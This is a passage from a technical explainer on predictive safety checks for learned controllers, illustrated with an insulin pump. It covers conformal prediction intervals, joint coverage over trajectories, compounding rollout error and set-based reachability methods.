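2. Run the predictor on $k$ held-out cases and record the size of each error.
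3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Compute $p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Use the $p$th smallest error, $C$, as the radius, so that a prediction $\hat{y}$ gives the interval from $\hat{y} - C$ to $\hat{y} + C$.

With $k = 99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 14 mg/dL, a prediction of 88 gives an interval of 74 to 102 and a worst-case margin of +4 against the limit of 70.

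The guarantee holds because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is ranked with the 99 old errors, so the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error is at least 95%. This doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed. A bad predictor gets the same coverage as a good one, but its intervals are wider.

When $p = k$, the recipe reduces to the largest-error rule. When $p > k$, there is no $p$-th smallest error, so the interval is infinite. At $\delta = 0.05$, a finite interval requires at least 19 held-out errors, which give $p = 19$. With 18 errors, $p$ is still 19, so the interval is infinite and the check would have to block every action.

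Conformal prediction can also correct the intervals from the other methods. The engineer divides each held-out error by the spread that a dropout network or an ensemble gave for that case, then applies the recipe to the ratios. If the 95th smallest ratio is 2.6, the interval must extend 2.6 standard deviations to either side instead of 1.96. The intervals are still wider where the spread is larger, but the held-out errors set the overall scale. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) lists several uses of conformal prediction as a calibration layer on top of a learned set of reachable states.

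### Exchangeable errors

The ranking argument requires the errors to be exchangeable. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) defines this as every possible order of the errors being equally likely, which is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution.

Successive errors from one patient are not exchangeable, because a large error at 2:00 makes a large error at 2:03 more likely. Lindemann and colleagues therefore treat each whole trajectory as one case. To calibrate predictions made half an hour ahead, they would take one such prediction's error from each trajectory, and the trajectories are independent.

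The definition of a case also determines which patients the guarantee covers. Suppose an engineer has 99 days of data from ten patients. If the days are exchangeable, the guarantee applies to another day from the same ten patients, but not to an eleventh patient, whose glucose may be consistently harder to predict. To cover new patients, the engineer needs data from many patients, with each patient counted as one case.

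*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) uses one long series rather than exchangeable trajectories. It assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time, and that it meets some regularity conditions. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the intervals during operation, assumes less but controls the miss rate only in the long run.

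### What average coverage leaves out

The 95% coverage is an average over both the calibration data the engineer might collect and the states the system might be in.

If the engineer collects unusually easy calibration cases, all later intervals will be too narrow. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that the true coverage for a given calibration set is random and follows a beta distribution, which narrows as the set grows. With 99 errors and $\delta = 0.05$, the standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so a true coverage of 92% would not be unusual. With 999 errors, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

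*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the calibration set actually collected. An engineer can get such a guarantee by using a larger held-out error to set the interval. With 99 held-out errors, using the 95th smallest gives only about 56% confidence that the true coverage is at least 95%. Using the 98th smallest raises the confidence to 96% but widens the intervals.

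Averaging over states is a more serious problem for a safety check. Suppose glucose is falling fast in 2% of cases, and the prediction intervals miss the true value in all of them. If the intervals cover 96.9% of the remaining cases, overall coverage is still 0.98 × 96.9% ≈ 95%. In general, average coverage of $1 - \delta$ allows zero coverage in any group of states that makes up at most a share $\delta$ of cases. A well-controlled patient rarely comes close to hypoglycemia, so the states in which an override matters most can easily form such a group. More calibration data of the same kind doesn't help, because average coverage can be exactly right while the intervals still miss in the dangerous states.

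The basic recipe makes this worse because it gives the same width in every state. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) uses conformalized quantile regression, which lets the width vary. This method trains a network to predict quantiles, such as the level below which 5% of outcomes fall in a given state. For this quantile, the training loss is 0.95 per unit when the prediction is above the true value and 0.05 per unit when it is below, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes fall below the prediction. A second quantile gives the upper end of the interval. The conformal step then measures how far true values in held-out data fall outside the predicted range, and widens or narrows all the ranges by the same amount. If the network has learned that outcomes vary more when glucose is falling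 fast, the interval is wider in those states. But the guarantee is still an average over states, and the network has few examples of rare states to learn from.

An engineer can also calibrate each group of states separately. The guarantee then applies within each group, but every group needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage. If glucose is falling fast in one case out of 50, collecting 19 such cases takes about 950 cases on average. The groups must be defined using only information available at the time of the prediction. For example, an engineer can group states where glucose is falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute, but can't group states where the patient is about to become hypoglycemic, because that isn't known yet.

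Correct coverage alone doesn't ensure that the intervals come close to every state the system can reach. According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, that also requires conditions on the system and on how the data are spread.

### From one step to the whole trajectory

A check on "always above 70" relies on the intervals for all time steps at once. Suppose a predictor covers the next hour in twelve 5-minute steps, and each interval has a coverage of 95%. The share of glucose curves that stay inside all twelve intervals depends on how the misses overlap:

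- If the same 5% of curves miss at every step, 95% stay inside throughout.
- If the misses are independent, the share is $0.95^{12}$, or 54%.
- If no curve misses more than once, 12 × 5% = 60% of curves miss somewhere and only 40% stay inside.

The 40% comes from the union bound, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Without knowledge of how the misses overlap, 40% is all that the twelve intervals guarantee. More generally, *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that with a miss probability of $\alpha$ at each of $k$ steps, joint coverage is at least $1 - \min(1, k\alpha)$. At 5% per step, the guaranteed coverage is zero from 20 steps on. Glucose errors usually persist from one step to the next, so the true joint coverage is probably above 54%, but an engineer would have to measure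 it before relying on it.

To guarantee joint coverage of $1 - \delta$ over $H$ steps, Lindemann and colleagues divide the miss probability by $H$ and apply the conformal recipe at each step with $\delta/H$. The intervals are finite only if the required rank does not exceed the number of calibration trajectories $k$:

$$\left\lceil (k+1)\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{H}\right) \right\rceil \le k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (k+1)\,\frac{\delta}{H} \ge 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{H}{\delta} - 1 .$$

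With $\delta = 0.05$, the engineer needs at least 239 trajectories for twelve steps and 3,999 for 200 steps. With exactly 3,999, the radius at each step is the largest error among them, so one bad trajectory can widen the region considerably.

### One error per trajectory

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the union bound by reducing each trajectory to a single number. If $R_t$ is the error at step $t$, the number is the largest weighted error,

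$$R = \max(\alpha_1 R_1, \ldots, \alpha_H R_H),$$

where the $\alpha_t$ are positive weights. They apply the conformal recipe once, to these maxima. If the new trajectory's maximum is at most $C$, every weighted error is at most $C$ too, so the error at step $t$ is at most $C/\alpha_t$. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both bounds side by side and uses the same reasoning for the maximum. The minimum number of calibration trajectories for 95% joint coverage is now 19, whatever the number of steps.

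Errors usually grow with time, so with equal weights, the large errors at the last step determine the radius at every step, and the early intervals are far too wide. Suppose the typical glucose error is 5 mg/dL at the first step and 25 at the last. If the weights are 1/5 and 1/25 and $C$ is 2, the radii are 10 and 50 mg/dL. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that make $C$ as small as possible while adding up to 1. They use a separate part of the held-out data for this, because choosing the weights on the same trajectories that set $C$ would break exchangeability.

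Cleaveland and colleagues compared the maximum with the union bound in 100 random trials on a simulated F-16 and 100 on simulated pedestrians, with a target of 95% joint coverage. For the F-16's altitude over 25 steps, average coverage was 95.3% with the maximum and 99.3% with the union bound. For pedestrians over 20 steps, it was 95.6% and 99.5%. The union bound's excess coverage comes from wider regions, which would mean more overrides in a safety check. The maximum narrowed the regions more for pedestrians, which Cleaveland and colleagues attribute to the longer tails of the pedestrian error distribution. With longer tails, the error near the very top of the ranked list, which the union bound uses, is much larger than the error at 95%.

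*TRACE-CRC* describes another alternative that also avoids dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps. It uses a copula, a statistical model of how errors at different steps occur together. Cleaveland and colleagues object that copula methods need a lot of extra calibration data.

Most recent work builds on the maximum. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the weighted version to get tighter bounds for a controller in an unknown environment. *Transformer-Enhanced Data-Driven Output Reachability with Conformal Coverage Guarantees* (2026) gives a guarantee for each step and uses a single score for each trajectory to give a joint guarantee. *Transformer-Accelerated Interpolated Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2026) also takes the maximum over the components of the state, so one number covers them all.

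*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) centers a box of possible errors on the average error, which removes any constant bias, and rotates the box to match the directions in which the errors vary most. Earlier methods center the box on zero and align its sides with the components of the state. Suppose the errors in two components reach 10 in either direction but never differ by more than 2. A box aligned with the components has an area of 20 × 20 = 400, while a rotated box has an area of about 80.

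The smaller area doesn't always improve the worst-case margin. If the margin depends on the difference between the two components, the turned box lowers the largest possible error from 20 to 2. If it depends on the first component alone, the largest error rises from 10 to 11, because a corner of the turned box extends past the original box. A designer should therefore compare regions by the margin they give rather than by their size.

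In their largest test, Hashemi and colleagues covered 4,000 time steps of a simulated vehicle powertrain with 27 state components. They used 10,000 calibration trajectories for a joint coverage of 95%, including an allowance for a small difference between simulation and reality. Building one region per step and combining them with the union bound would require at least 79,999 trajectories, even without that allowance. They also found their regions tighter than those of the earlier method on a simulated four-rotor drone, but they show this only graphically.

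Joint coverage at every time step does not cover the moments between steps. Alvarez and colleagues extend the maximum to continuous time by using a limit on how fast the state can change. Suppose the predicted glucose level is 80 at two readings 5 minutes apart, with a radius of 8, so the lowest level at either reading is 72. If glucose can change by at most 2 mg/dL per minute, it can fall another 5 in the 2.5 minutes between a reading and the midpoint, to 67. A check of only the readings would miss this possible violation. When the limit on the rate of change is unknown, they estimate it from more frequently sampled trajectories. Even these underestimate the steepest change, so they add a correction based on how much the estimate rose when sampling became more frequent. The estimated limit has its own miss probability, which counts against the total.

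### Calibrating the states or the margin

In the methods so far, the engineer calibrates regions for the states, and the check minimizes the margin over them. Lindemann and colleagues call this the indirect method. Their direct method calibrates the margin itself. For each held-out trajectory, they compute the margin of the predicted curve and subtract the margin of the true curve. The conformal recipe turns these differences into a constant $C$, and the check passes an action only if the predicted margin is greater than $C$. If the predicted glucose curve has a margin of +12 and $C$ is 9, the true margin is at least +3 with 95% probability.

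The direct method is less cautious for two reasons. It ranks one number per trajectory, so it doesn't divide $\delta$ by the number of steps. It also counts only errors in the dangerous direction. If the true margin is far better than predicted, the difference is negative and never counts as a miss, whereas a region around a predicted state treats errors in both directions alike.

Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods in the previous section's F-16 test, which has a 750-meter floor and 200 time steps. They trained a network on 1,520 trajectories to predict the altitude, calibrated with 5,680 others and tested on 100 more, with $\delta = 0.05$. The direct method uses the 5,397th smallest of the 5,680 differences. The indirect method needs rank ⌈5,681 × 0.99975⌉ = 5,680 at each step, so its radius is the largest calibration error at that step. This makes its regions wider and its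 margins lower.

In 96 of the 100 test flights, the predicted margin exceeded the true margin by no more than $C$. With only 100 flights, this result is consistent with any true coverage from about 90% to 99%, including the 95% target. With both methods, every flight that the check classified as safe stayed above 750 meters.

Lindemann and colleagues tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator. The simulator runs in real time, so they had only 200 calibration trajectories for each controller. With 200 trajectories, the indirect method gives finite regions for at most 10 time steps at $\delta = 0.05$, so they used only the direct method. The bound on the margin held in 95 of 100 test drives for each controller. One car left the permitted part of the lane although the check had declared it safe.

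The direct method's disadvantage is that $C$ is specific to one requirement. If the requirement has a single limit, changing that limit, for example from "always above 70" to "always above 80", leaves $C$ the same because the limit cancels in the difference between the two margins. But if the time window changes or the designer adds a second condition, the engineer has to recompute all the differences, though the predictor needs no retraining.

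Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi train a network to predict the range of the margin from the present state, without predicting future states. Their monitor labels a state as uncertain if the range includes zero. They need to train a new network for each new requirement, although they can combine existing monitors for requirements joined by "and" or "or."

### Uncertainty about the present state

The predictor also relies on sensor measurements of the system's current state, and these contain errors. Conformal prediction can account for these errors if the calibration data contain the true values. Suppose an engineer calibrates a glucose predictor against later readings from the same sensor. The interval then covers the next sensor reading, not the patient's actual glucose. If the sensor always reads 30 mg/dL too high, that offset does not appear in the calibration errors. If the engineer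 compares the predictions with laboratory blood measurements, the errors include the offset and the interval widens.

Another approach calibrates a set of possible present states and requires an action to be safe for all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a taxiway's centerline. The paper divides the aircraft's safe positions into five ranges of distance from the centerline and three of heading, which gives 15 states. A neural network estimates the state from an image, and the conformal step turns the estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

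The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Suppose the set contains "left of the centerline" and "on the centerline." If going straight and turning right are safe in the first state, and all three directions are safe in the second, the aircraft may go straight or turn right. To determine whether an action is safe in a single state, the shield computes the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway or turn too far within five steps, assuming the best possible later actions, and compares it with a threshold between 10% and 30%.

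If the set contains states on both sides of the taxiway, there may be no action that is safe in all of them. Scarbro and colleagues call the aircraft stuck in this case and leave the response to a fallback, such as stopping or taking another image. They tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% with images from a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft. They used the network's measured error rates to compute the probabilities of failing and getting stuck over up to 30 steps. At 95%, the aircraft completed its run more often than with a shield that relied on a single estimate. Higher coverage made failures rarer but produced larger sets, so the aircraft got stuck more often and was often less successful than with the single-estimate shield.

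The coverage applies to one image at a time. Over 30 images, the union bound guarantees joint coverage of at least 85% if the coverage per image is 99.5%, but gives no guarantee if it is 95%. The guarantee also assumes that the images during operation resemble the calibration images, which Scarbro and colleagues took from random positions on the taxiway. A robot under the shield's control visits some positions much more often than others, so they do not claim that their shield meets the stated safety level. They suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating the process, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

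## Why do errors grow when a one-step predictor is fed its own output?

Many learned predictors give only the next state. To look an hour ahead in 5-minute steps, a program runs such a predictor on the current reading, then feeds each prediction back in as the next input until it has twelve predictions. A predictor used this way is an iterated predictor, and the sequence it produces is a rollout. Only the first input is a measurement. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on four-rotor drones, explains that from the second step on, the model starts from a state that its own earlier errors have shifted away from the true one.

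### The compounding bound

The error after any step has two parts: the new error that the predictor makes in that step, and the old error, which the dynamics may enlarge or shrink. Let $F$ be the true dynamics and $\hat F$ the learned predictor. After $k$ steps the true state is $x_k$, the predicted state is $\hat x_k$, and $e_k$ is the distance between them. The actions are the same in both cases, so the formulas can omit them. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, add and subtract $F(\hat x_k)$, the state that the real system would reach if it started from the predicted state:

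$$e_{k+1} = \lVert \hat F(\hat x_k) - F(x_k) \rVert \le \lVert \hat F(\hat x_k) - F(\hat x_k) \rVert + \lVert F(\hat x_k) - F(x_k) \rVert \le \varepsilon + L\,e_k .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error that the predictor makes in one step. $L$ is again a Lipschitz constant, this time of the dynamics instead of the margin: the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. If the rollout starts from the true state, $e_0 = 0$. Then $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, $e_2 \le \varepsilon + L\varepsilon$, and in general

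$$e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) .$$

For $L \ne 1$ the sum equals $(L^k - 1)/(L - 1)$. With a one-step error of at most 1 mg/dL, the bound on the glucose error in mg/dL is as follows.

| $L$ | after 10 steps | after 20 steps | after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 57.3 | 443 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is 10 in the first row. When $L$ is 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and when $L$ is above 1, it grows exponentially. An error of $e_0$ in the starting state adds $L^k e_0$ to the bound after $k$ steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) includes this term. If the glucose sensor reads 10 mg/dL too high, the term adds 3.5 mg/dL to the bound after ten steps with $L = 0.9$ and 26 mg/dL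 with $L = 1.1$.

### Which Lipschitz constant, and where the one-step bound must hold

In this derivation, $L$ is a property of the true system, and $\varepsilon$ must bound the predictor's error at the predicted states. $L$ is hard to obtain because nobody has exact equations for a patient, and $\varepsilon$ is hard to obtain because held-out records show only what followed the patient's actual states, not what would have followed the predicted ones.

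*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound with the learned model's Lipschitz constant $L$. This amounts to adding and subtracting $\hat F(x_k)$ instead of $F(\hat x_k)$, so the new error is $\lVert \hat F(x_k) - F(x_k) \rVert$, the predictor's error at the true state, which is exactly what held-out data measure. An engineer can also compute an upper bound on $L$ from the network's weights, without knowing the patient's physiology. This version therefore suits a learned predictor better, although the largest error observed in held-out data is only a statistical bound on future errors.

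A Lipschitz constant computed from weights can be far too high to be useful. Song and Cai study models of graphs, such as networks of software agents that call one another, and estimate the constant from the graph's connections and the model's weights. Their estimates for seven kinds of graph run from 8.7 to 225, so even the lowest allows errors to grow 8.7-fold at every step. Yet the median measured error stayed roughly level between steps 4 and 32, and it was smallest for the kind of graph with the estimate of 225. Some rollouts diverged, including all three on a kind of graph with an estimate of only 24, so in these tests the estimate was also a poor guide to where trouble would occur.

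### What the bound leaves out

The bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, but the one-step error can be much larger at states unlike any in the training data. After several steps, the predictor's own output may be such a state, for example glucose falling fast with hardly any active insulin. If $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and rises by 20% with each step, the total after ten steps with $L = 1$ is 26 instead of 10. Using the learned model's constant for $L$ doesn't remove the problem. The one-step error is then measured only at true states, but $L$ must hold everywhere between the true and predicted states, and a network can be much steeper where it had no training data.

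*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) splits the rollout error of a model used for visual planning into the errors added at each step and how those errors propagate through later steps. A linear approximation of the propagation left a growing share of the error unexplained as the rollout got longer, which illustrates the difficulty of extrapolating from local behavior.

A second omission makes the bound too pessimistic. It adds up the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. For a predictor with linear dynamics, *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) gives an exact expression instead of a bound. If $d_j$ is the signed error that arises in the step after step $j$, and multiplication by $A$ carries an error through one step of the model, then the rollout error is

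$$x_k - \hat x_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} A^{\,k-1-j}\, d_j .$$

With $A = 1$, ten errors of +1 add up to 10. If the ten errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. For $A = 0.9$, the standard deviation is 2.2, compared with a total of 6.5 when every error is +1. For $A = 1.1$, it is 5.2, compared with 15.9. The total can also shrink from one step to the next. With $A = 1$, an error of +3 followed by one of −2 leaves a total of +1.

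Glucose errors are probably closer to the same-sign case. If a predictor's inputs don't include a snack, its glucose predictions will be too low at each step until the food is absorbed. Its average error over all the training data may be zero while its errors during any one hour all have the same sign.

The derivation also assumes that the real system and the rollout receive the same actions. A check that looks several steps ahead may instead run the learned controller on each predicted state, and the predicted actions then drift from the real ones as the predicted states do. Song and colleagues write the combined sensitivity as the direct effect of the state plus its effect through the controller's response. They use this sum to explain why training a controller through long rollouts can be unstable, but it also determines how a small error propagates through a rollout.

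Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL by the next step, and glucose would otherwise stay level. A mild controller gives 0.005 units for every mg/dL above target. If the predicted glucose is 10 mg/dL too high, the predicted dose is 0.05 units too high and lowers the next predicted value by an extra 2 mg/dL, so the error shrinks to 8. An aggressive controller gives 0.06 units per mg/dL. Its predicted dose is 0.6 units too high, which lowers the next predicted value by an extra 24 mg/dL. The error goes from +10 to −14, then keeps changing sign and growing by 40% per step. A neural network can also change its action abruptly between similar states. If it suspends insulin below 80 mg/dL, it gives none at a predicted value of 79 but does give some at a true value of 81.

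### Passing the center forward or passing the set forward

A flowpipe needs an interval at every step as well as a best guess. The easiest way to get these intervals is to feed only the center of each one back into the predictor and draw the usual one-step interval around each new center, but the resulting intervals are too narrow from the second step on.

Suppose glucose is 83 mg/dL, the predictor expects a fall of 4 per step, and its one-step error is at most 3. It predicts 79 after one step, so the first interval is 76 to 82. Feeding 79 back in gives a prediction of 75, and applying the same error bound gives a second interval of 72 to 78. The worst-case margin against the limit of 70 is +2, so the check passes the action. But the true level after one step could be 76, and it could then fall by the expected 4 plus an error of 3, to 69. The correct second interval is 69 to 81, with a worst-case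 margin of −1, so the override should fire.

The same problem affects intervals with a stated probability. A one-step interval with 95% coverage contains the true next state 95% of the time when the input is a true state. If one-step errors are independent, normally distributed and carried forward without growing or shrinking, an interval of that width covers 83% of true values at the second step and 46% at the tenth. If the first error instead repeats at every step, coverage at the tenth is about 16%. Conformal prediction does not fix this when the engineer calibrates it on one-step errors, because errors from predicted inputs are not exchangeable with errors from true inputs. The engineer has to run the rollout on held-out trajectories and calibrate each step on the errors that occur at that step.

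Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect on a published model of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D. The model has five output networks on a shared base, and their disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. The released program averages the five predictions and feeds the average back to all five networks, so their disagreement reflects only the latest step. After 100 steps, or 2 seconds, the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, against 68% for a calibrated estimate. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, this coverage rose to 33%. Feeding back the average therefore caused much of the shortfall, but not all of it, since coverage was only 16% even at the first step, before errors could accumulate.

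The correct procedure applies the predictor to every state in the current set, then enlarges the result by the one-step error bound. That bound must hold for every state in the set, so a set that has grown beyond the training data needs a larger one. Calculating the next set is simple for a single component such as glucose, because a continuous function maps an interval to another interval. With several components, the program also has to decide how to describe the set's shape.

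### The wrapping effect

The simplest description of the possible states is a box, with one interval per component. A prediction step usually turns the box into a shape that is no longer an axis-aligned box. If the program replaces this shape with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains it, the new box includes corners that no real state can reach. At the next step, the program treats these corners as possible states, moves them forward and adds new ones, a process called the wrapping effect.

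*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses a standard example by Moore, in which every state circles the origin at constant speed. A square of width 0.1 centered on (1, 0) stands on one corner after a turn of 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has a width of $0.1 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 0.141$. Turning that box another 45 degrees and drawing a new upright box around it gives a width of 0.2. After eight turns the original square is back where it started and still has a width of 0.1, but the box has a width of $0.1 \times (\sqrt 2)^8 = 1.6$ and covers 256 times the square's area.

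Suppose a state is safe if it stays within 1.5 of the origin. The farthest corner of the true square is always at a distance of 1.05, so the worst-case margin is +0.45 throughout. After seven turns, the farthest corner of the re-boxed set is at 1.8, so the check overrides the controller even though every true state was safe. Shorter time steps make the overestimate worse. For a turn by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees, the width grows by a factor of $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. At one degree this factor is only 1.017, but a full circle takes 360 steps, and the box ends up about 480 times as wide as the square.

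Rotation of this kind is common in controlled systems. In a patient with an artificial pancreas, high glucose leads to more active insulin, which lowers glucose. Then the insulin fades and glucose can rise again, so a plot of glucose against active insulin traces a loop. Wrapping is conservative, unlike passing the center forward, but the box grows so fast that every action soon looks dangerous.

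### Ellipsoids, zonotopes and sampled trajectories

The rotated square causes trouble only because the program uses upright boxes. A circle avoids this problem because rotation doesn't change it. More generally, any linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so the program can carry ellipsoids forward exactly.

The program loses precision when it adds the one-step error, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Suppose one ellipse reaches 1 unit sideways and 0.1 upward, and another reaches 0.1 sideways and 1 upward. Their sum reaches 1.1 both sideways and upward, but the smallest ellipse that contains it is a circle of radius 1.42. The worst-case margin for a requirement on one component is then 0.32 too low, and further steps can add to this. Converting back to boxes also loses precision. *Lagrangian Reachabililty* (2017), a method that carries ellipsoids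 through differential equations, loses considerably more when it encloses them in upright boxes than it would with boxes along the ellipsoid's own axes.

Zonotopes avoid the problem with sums. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) defines a zonotope by a center $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_p$, called generators. The zonotope contains every point $c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_p g_p$ in which each $\alpha_i$ lies between −1 and 1. The square in Moore's example has two generators, (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05), and the program turns the square by turning these two vectors. To add two zonotopes, the program adds their centers and joins their lists of generators, which gives the exact sum. The affine arithmetic from the section on computing the margin is the same method in different notation, with one symbol for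 each generator.

But the list of generators gets longer with every step. If the state has two components and the one-step error is a box, each step adds two generators, so a set that begins with two has 42 after 20 steps. Programs therefore merge generators from time to time. *RAZeR* (2026) shows that merging them into a box after every step brings the wrapping effect back, so a designer has to trade a shorter list against a tighter set. A neural network is also not linear, so the image of a zonotope under it is not a zonotope. The program must enclose that image in a new zonotope, which adds some width.

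Other set methods also trade precision against computing time. Taylor models describe the set with polynomials, which can follow curved shapes. *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches for Control* (2023) notes that combining them with new sensor readings takes a lot of computation, a drawback for a check that repeats every cycle. It also finds no general solution for nonlinear systems. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* covers the set with many small boxes instead of one large one, but in Moore's example it needs more and more boxes as time passes, even though the true set is a square that never grows.

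Instead of computing sets, a program can run many sampled trajectories. It draws possible starting states, adds a random error at each step and lets each trajectory continue from its own values. This avoids wrapping and works with any neural network and any controller, but it provides no guarantee, since the sample may not include the worst trajectory. The sampled errors must also be realistic. If the program draws a fresh independent error at every step while the real errors persist, the trajectories will spread far too little. In the earlier example, they would spread by 3.2 instead of 10 after ten steps. Singh's robot models show a similar shortfall. Even with three networks trained separately and each continuing from its own predictions, the true value was within one standard deviation only 48% of the time after 100 steps.

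### How fast errors grow in practice

The most detailed recent measurements also concern the ANYmal robot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained networks to predict the robot's 45 state components 50 times a second. Singh trained some with teacher forcing, where each prediction starts from the true previous state, and others with rollout training, where the network predicts eight steps in a row from its own output and learns from the errors along the way. Singh used ten 20-second recordings and held each out once. The table gives the error of the teacher-forced networks divided by that of the rollout-trained ones.

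| 1 step | 24 steps (0.48 s) | 100 steps (2 s) | 368 steps (7.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing was slightly more accurate than rollout training one step ahead, but its error was five times as large at the end. From step 29 on, it was worse than assuming that the robot's state would not change at all. After 2 seconds, its predicted joint angles were off by 7.0 degrees, compared with 3.4 for rollout training. Its predicted position was off by 0.84 meters after 1.5 meters of travel, compared with 0.51 for rollout training. Both position errors were larger than the 0.45 meters that results from assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity. Training four times as long reduced the errors of both methods but did not change their order.

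Singh also measured how fast a tiny difference between two copies of the same rollout grows, which is an average version of $L$. In networks trained one step ahead, the difference grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or about 1.2% per step, making it 3.4 times as large after 2 seconds. In networks trained on eight of their own steps, it shrank at a rate of 0.43 per second, leaving 42% after 2 seconds, and it shrank faster still in those trained on 32 steps. Singh's results suggest that training can at least stop a model from amplifying its errors, although Rao and colleagues argue that better training losses can't remove compounding from models that predict states. Their alternative also feeds predictions back, though as internal representations instead of physical states, so the derivation above still applies to it.

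A model that damps its errors can still be inaccurate. The eight-step networks multiply an error by 0.991 per step on average, which puts the ceiling $\varepsilon/(1-L)$ at more than 100 times the one-step error. In Singh's main comparison, 17 simulators were less accurate after 100 steps than assuming no change, and 15 of them did not amplify small differences. The robot's published model, which Singh did not train, amplified small differences but had low errors, perhaps because it was trained on far more data or on the test recordings themselves. These results all come from one simulated robot trotting on flat ground, and both of Singh's papers use the same recordings, so neither independently confirms the other.

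Short tests are unreliable for other systems too. *HaM-World* (2026) compares its model with an established one, TD-MPC2, on four control tasks. The new model had the lower error on all four tasks at 3 steps, on two at 10 steps and on none at 20. TD-MPC2's error started much higher but hardly grew. A third model, DreamerV3, had the highest error throughout, and its squared error rose from 7.2 at 3 steps to 80.2 at 20.

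Averages can also hide the trajectories that matter most to a safety check. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) tested five kinds of model on a double pendulum, whose motion is very sensitive to its starting state. For the most accurate kind, the mean squared error was 0.060 over the first 2 seconds and 2.109 over the full 10. The median error over the first 2 seconds was 0.001, so a few trajectories with large early errors account for most of the 0.060 mean.

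Errors can level off before the rollout ends. In *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026), the error of a fluid-flow model passed 1 on a normalized scale at about step 33 and leveled off between 5 and 6 from about step 140. Although the error had stopped growing by then, the prediction no longer tracked the true flow. The error of a version trained to limit amplification stayed bounded throughout.

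A check would benefit from a signal that shows during the rollout when the predictions have stopped being useful. Singh tested several signals that do not require knowing the true future, such as whether the predicted joint angles change in line with the predicted joint speeds. Each was scored on how well it picked out the steps where the model did worse than assuming no change, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect signal. The joint signal scored 0.54 and the step-by-step growth rate 0.50. Simply counting the steps since the last measurement scored 0.64.

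## How far ahead should the check look, and with what kind of predictor?

Prediction errors usually grow with every step, which is a reason to look only a short way ahead. But insulin works slowly. If a dose given now would push glucose below 70 mg/dL in 50 minutes, a check with a 30-minute horizon would allow it. A three-hour horizon would include the low, but by then the prediction interval may be so wide that it reaches below 70 for every dose, including no insulin at all. The check would then override every action the controller proposes.

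### The shortest useful horizon

A warning helps only if the fallback controller still has time to act on it. The horizon must therefore cover the sensing delay, the delay before a new action takes effect, and the time the fallback needs to bring the system under control. Take a pump that acts every 5 minutes, and assume for illustration that:

- the sensor shows glucose as it was 10 minutes ago;
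- a change in background insulin starts to affect glucose after 15 minutes;
- the fallback, which suspends insulin, then needs 20 minutes to stop a fall.

The lower limit is 45 minutes, or nine steps, counted from the moment the reading describes. Because the check runs only every 5 minutes, it can detect a coming low up to 5 minutes late, so the designer should add a step, making ten steps, or 50 minutes.

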